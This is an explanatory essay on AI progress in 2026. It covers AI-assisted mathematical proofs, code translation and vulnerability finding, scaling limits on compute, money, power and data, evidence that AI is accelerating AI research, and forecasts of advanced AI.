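METR's tasks exist to measure AI systems, and few people need the answers for anything else. In 2026, AI systems also solved problems that people had worked on for decades and wrote a great deal of ordinary software. How strongly these results suggest that AI systems will become very powerful depends on how much people guided the systems and how people could check the results.

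### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts from the series

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers s for which the series has no finite sum. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that, apart from well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Up to a trillion, for example, the standard estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis implies that it is off by at most 1.1 million.

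Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt improved a related result. In October OpenAI released two proofs of a weaker version. By November AI had shown that the remaining zeros lie at most 3/8 from Riemann's line, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Before 2026 nobody had ruled out zeros almost 1/2 from the line.

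On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a timeline from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related argument, to 16 November. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then steered Claude towards a setting where combining them might also work. Claude did much of the remaining work, in areas of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes repeated attempts in which his expertise played a major role, so the proof is stronger evidence of what an expert can do with an AI system than of what the system can do alone.

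Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published only a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and even that had 17 million lines. Such a proof can still mislead people if the formal statement doesn't match the famous one, if the code doesn't compile, if it proves something else, or if it exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) rules out each of these:

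- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code.
- Two independent programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

One of the checkers needed only 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

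Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks.

Few people had expected the result so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had predicted it for about 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

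### Hundreds of results from short prompts

Suppose every point in a network must get one of k colours, and every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, you can easily find a solution by picking a colour for one point, following the links, and trying another colour if the rules clash. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about networks where some rules must fail. He conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where 99% of the rules can hold at once from one where only 1% can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

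The conjecture implies limits on many practical methods. One example is the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a Lean version. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found a "completely new bizarre code" in the argument, and wrote that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who had also been making progress, and who rushed to publish a milestone after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

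The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI published that day (other counts are higher). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model that the company had begun training only on 28 August. Its speed surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Almost all the results came from a simple prompt, so people contributed little beyond the problems and the mathematics the model had learned from.

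Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in compute. If the failed attempts cost the same, the total cost per success was about $1,000 to $11,000, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

Some of the results have also been checked more thoroughly than others. OpenAI provided complete Lean proofs for 42%, and within four days it had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, does not match the written one, as Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

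Only 21% of the model's results were counterexamples, and most of the others were proofs of general statements. In November, both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a quantity much like the determinant of a matrix. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this result as an algebraic warm-up to the question of whether P equals NP.

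OpenAI then settled how fast anyone can multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. OpenAI's model had already found one that takes about n^(9/4) steps, and it now proved that no method has a smaller exponent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a limit of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The result may have little economic value. Earlier record-setting methods beat simpler ones only on tables far larger than anyone uses, and the same may be true of this one.

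### A five-page counterexample and fifty calculations

If we rotate ordinary space about an axis, most points move, but points on the axis stay on it, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space. Physicists use this kind of space in quantum mechanics.

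On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers. One counterexample was enough to settle the question, which helps explain why the paper is so short. Mathematicians can read it far more easily than the Riemann proof.

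Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a more routine kind of research in *TheoPhysEval*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. The graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found.

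Even so, 50 problems leave some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 90% would solve 49 or 50 of them about 3% of the time. The larger limitation is that physicists had already decided what to calculate and stated each problem precisely. Much of a physicist's job is finding an important question and simplifying it until someone can calculate the answer.

### Software and its weaknesses

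Bun is a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than any person could write. But the old program defined most of what the new one should do, and programmers could compare the two, whereas building a new product requires first finding out what customers want.

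AI has also become very good at finding mistakes in existing programs. By mid-November people had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that VulnCheck, a security firm, credits AI with most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Fixing the flaws is slower than finding them. In Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 4% fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A maintainer has to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it.

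On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't judge how much people guided the work. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Neither the agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public, and the companies said that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected.

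### Why output can lag behind ability

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at an ordinary firm that pushed them to use AI and ordered them to double their output. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that quality didn't collapse, but the firm may not have got twice as much useful software, because developers under orders to double a count can split their work into smaller changes or take on less important jobs.

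The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Simple arithmetic can explain much of the gap. If a share s of the work on a release gets k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

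1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

An increase of 180% means k is 2.8, and 30% more releases means the whole job is 1.3 times as fast. The formula then gives s ≈ 0.36. These figures are what we would expect if coding had been a little over a third of the work, with the rest going to planning, review, testing and talking to customers. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56% unless the other work got faster too.

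This is a rough model. Some of the extra code may go into projects that nobody releases, and 180% is the top of the measured range. The formula also doesn't explain the downloads. People have limited time and money for new software, so another app may take users from an existing one without creating much value.

In medicine, clinical trials are an even slower step. Rentosertib is a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. In September 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks regulators for approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

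### Institutions and the pace of change

Because of delays like these, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They urge governments and other institutions to reform so that they can adapt.

The repair of security flaws, the software releases and rentosertib all fit this view, but the translation of Bun fits it less well. A single project controlled the code and decided whether to accept the result, so a job that would once have taken a team many months took less than two weeks. Organisations can also hurry when they have a strong reason. After finding the weaknesses in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Institutions slow AI's effects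 by very different amounts, and firms that can act without waiting for regulators or customers may change much faster than the rest of the economy.

### Whether mathematics foreshadows other fields

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues more narrowly that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI.

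Yudkowsky also answers the objection that AI companies had chosen famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very powerful AI, so it wasn't chosen in hindsight. This makes the proof much better evidence than a success selected from thousands of attempts. The proof still doesn't show whether the same abilities extend to work without a clear test, and Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

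So far, AI's success has extended to physics, cryptography and programming, but in each case someone could check the result. AI has done much worse on open-ended work. In the tests described earlier, reviewers rejected AI-written research papers, and METR's staff found no AI-designed test useful. These results fit the growing gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between verifiable and open-ended tasks, and they are evidence against the view that AI already matches experts in general.

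But Patel's claim is about the future, and AI's weakness at a task today is weak evidence of how long the weakness will last. OpenAI's model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous open problem. The Riemann proof came exactly six months later, in November, although Claude had failed on the hypothesis in August.

Long proofs also require some judgement. A computer can check a finished proof, but it can't reliably predict, weeks before the proof is finished, whether an approach will succeed. OpenAI's model had to choose its own approaches to problems that came with only a short prompt, so its training had evidently taught it more than how to pass the final check. That supports Patel. But a model that chooses badly in mathematics can discard the attempt and start again, losing little. A company can't try 4,000 business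 strategies and keep the ones that work, and it may take years to learn whether a single strategy worked.

Patel's forecast therefore depends on whether developers can train models on such work without a quick and reliable check. Developers might use expert graders or simulations, or skills learned in mathematics might transfer. The mathematical results are consistent with this, but they don't show that it will happen by 2030.

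### What each result supports

| Result | Form of the claim that it meets | Why it does not meet a stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Better than the best people in a valuable field, when working with an expert | Alpöge chose the problem and the early approach |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Better than the best people in a valuable field | People had posed the problem precisely |
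| Invariant subspace counterexample | Better than the best people in a valuable field | People had posed the problem precisely |
| TheoPhysEval | Better than the best people in cost, on one part of physics | Physicists chose and defined the calculations |
| Bun | Better than the best people in speed, on one kind of programming | An existing program served as the specification |
| Security flaws and cryptography | Better than the best people at finding some weaknesses | People still have to repair or replace the systems |
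| Studies of programmers | None | People did the job with AI's help |
| Rentosertib | None yet | Nobody knows whether the drug will pass its trial |

None of these results shows that AI can do most of the cognitive work of skilled professionals. The physics test and the translation of Bun come closest because they involve work that professionals are paid to do, but each covers only part of a job.

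The evidence for change on the scale of the industrial revolution is weaker still. One of Karnofsky's descriptions of transformative AI requires systems able to do the work that earned more than half of the world's wages, and programming earns only a small share of those wages. A 30% rise in software releases would be impressive for one industry, but many ordinary technologies have produced gains that large. The weaknesses in cryptography may affect more people than any of the other results, since almost everyone relies on encryption, but most of the resulting work will go into keeping existing systems safe.

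## Whether chips, power, data and research effort can keep growing

A scaling law predicts how much a model improves with more compute, but not whether anyone will supply that compute. The data centres that companies built between 2024 and 2026 show how much compute they have been willing to supply so far. To keep scaling up, they need money, electricity, chips and text, and researchers who keep finding better methods. AI systems now do part of that research.

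### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run whose size was known in mid-2026 was still that of Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4. At fivefold growth, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. A company may have trained a model that large without disclosing it, but with no known run of that size, the trend for the latest year is partly an assumption.

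Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Without the contribution from longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold (5^(2/3)).

The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if the company takes a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving customers. If a company with 12.5% grew its computing power fivefold a year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold,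 its share would double every year, and after three years it would need every AI chip in the world. The present rate can therefore last a few more years, but not a decade.

### Money

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion today, its equivalent in four years would cost $150 billion. Because chips are improving, a dollar also buys about 49% more computing power each year, so the computing power used in training has grown roughly fivefold a year (3.5 × 1.49).

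Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Two more years of growth at Anthropic's current pace would raise its spending from an annual rate of about $40 billion to about $640 billion.

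Larger companies are doing most of the building. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is much larger than what these companies will spend on AI in any one year. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash, including on buildings and equipment, than their businesses bring in. They can borrow to cover the difference for as long as lenders expect AI to be profitable.

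Revenue growth has given lenders some reason for confidence. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. While revenue grows that fast, companies can afford to triple or quadruple their spending on compute each year. If revenue growth fell to 50% a year, they would have to cut back long before they ran out of chips or electricity.

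### Electricity, chips and the 2030 estimate

Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest limit. Chip production would have allowed about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP and data about 2 × 10³⁰. All three estimates had wide ranges.

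The forecast is for a training run with 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Starting from July 2025, training runs would reach that size in spring 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year, and in early 2031 if it grew 2.9-fold a year.

We can also compare the forecast with existing and planned data centres. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Over a nine-month training run, at a typical 40% of that speed, each chip would do about 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 21 million H100s or their equivalent. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, about a sixth of what the run would need.

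There should be enough chips for this. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the combined computing power of two million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Supplying enough electricity is harder. The largest data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. If Colossus 2 needs one gigawatt, then at the same efficiency 21 million H100-equivalents would need 14 gigawatts, or seven if chips became twice as efficient. No single site draws close to that much, so a developer would have to split the run between sites. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies would have to start the last ones by 2028.

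The 2024 forecast therefore still looks achievable, though it depends more on money than it seemed to at the time. It also applies mainly to American companies. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

### Text

At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model of 41 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). That estimate already allows for training on good text several times. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

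A shortage of this size would do little harm to the model's performance if the corrected Chinchilla formula still holds for models so much larger than those it was fitted to. With the same compute and only 300 trillion tokens, the best choice is a model of 111 trillion parameters. The formula puts its loss at 0.0168 above the floor, compared with 0.0162 for the model trained with no limit on text. The larger drawback comes after training, when a model 2.7 times as large takes 2.7 times as much compute to write each token.

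Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text that models write. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degrade when each generation learns only from the previous one's output, because rare facts and phrasings disappear. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the damage stays limited if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it.

Synthetic data are most valuable when their correctness can be checked. A model can write a million proofs and a program can discard the wrong ones, leaving data with information the model did not reliably have. No program can check legal opinions in this way, so running out of human text would slow progress less in mathematics and programming than in work that depends on judgement.

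### The falling cost of a given ability

Progress also makes existing abilities cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on each of five tests in mathematics, science and games, using the cheapest model that could do it. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

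The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of between tenfold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study it cites found declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a second.

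Investors' money may be holding these prices down. One reader of the article, Nils Lehr, suspected that the curve would be much flatter if it included the AI companies' losses. Another pointed out that a firm using AI for open-ended work also pays for failed attempts and for a person to check the result, and those costs may not fall nearly as fast.

Even so, the trend weakens the common objection that powerful AI will cost too much to use. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a system that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in less than two years. This matters for strict definitions of AGI that limit cost, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

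### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal test scores, compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

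The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

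Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. But Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

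The finding surprised some well-informed people, which makes it more valuable as evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
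2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute for experiments, three times the progress needs nine times the labour, and twice the progress needs four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

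Anthropic's employees informally report a roughly 12-fold gain. Its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

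Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. Faster researchers want to run more experiments, so a company has every reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour and research compute both grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain. On this view, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use compute too. But Tadepalli's explanation works only if research compute has been growing faster than it did before October 2025, since steady growth already contributed to the earlier pace.

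Another possible explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic simply got its gains from reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. nostalgebraist notes that the change is visible in the ordinary index for released models, without any internal data. The public evidence can't rule out this explanation. It makes a real acceleration at Anthropic likely, but how much AI contributed is still very uncertain.

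### Choosing experiments

AI can write code for researchers. If it could also decide which experiments to run, a company would get more from the same compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard for comparison.

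Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach some score, the model typically needed about 17. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results, however, did not similarly accelerate and doubled only every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. If an expert makes little progress between hour 20 and hour 40, a model that does only slightly better can pass the expert's final score in half the time.

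The models also had weaknesses that matter for research. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, though none of the human ones did either. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, as it usually is in real research, the models' efficiency fell by about half.

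Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found less sign of good judgement. Six leading models read recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 follow-up experiments and ranked them. Model judges rated 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals were better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than whichever proposal the model had written down first.

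Together, these tests suggest that AI is already useful for improving an idea by trial and error when there is a clear score. They give little evidence that AI can find the ideas that change a field. METR likewise reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

### Whether the feedback would sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results could speed it up further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each:

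- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because about two years' worth of progress on the index produced a very large increase in labour.
- **More labour provides more research.** This link could fail if researchers have to wait for compute to run their experiments. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps. It says little about the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
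- **More research produces better AI.** Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than he had believed, since some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

Progress on fixed compute would keep accelerating if each round of improvement produced a larger one in the next round of the same length, but the acceleration would fade if the improvements shrank. In Greenblatt's formula, 100 times more labour with the same research compute makes progress about 13 times as fast. If compute imposes a cap, the same labour might make it only three or four times as fast. A doubling fits both possibilities, so we can't tell from Anthropic's experience so far which is right. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way", and adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without a runaway loop.

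### Forecasts

Experts disagree about dates by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. The researcher Ege Erdil gave some of the more cautious recent estimates in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, and stress that the result is a naive extrapolation, not their own forecast.

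| Source | Date | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Median late 2028, against mid-2030 without their trend |
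| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels answered before METR's assessment and the autumn's mathematical results, so their medians may have changed since. Patel shortened his estimate by years because of the mathematical results, and he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. A forecast that can change this much in a few months needs a wide margin of error in both directions.

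Laboratories and governments may also choose to slow the growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.
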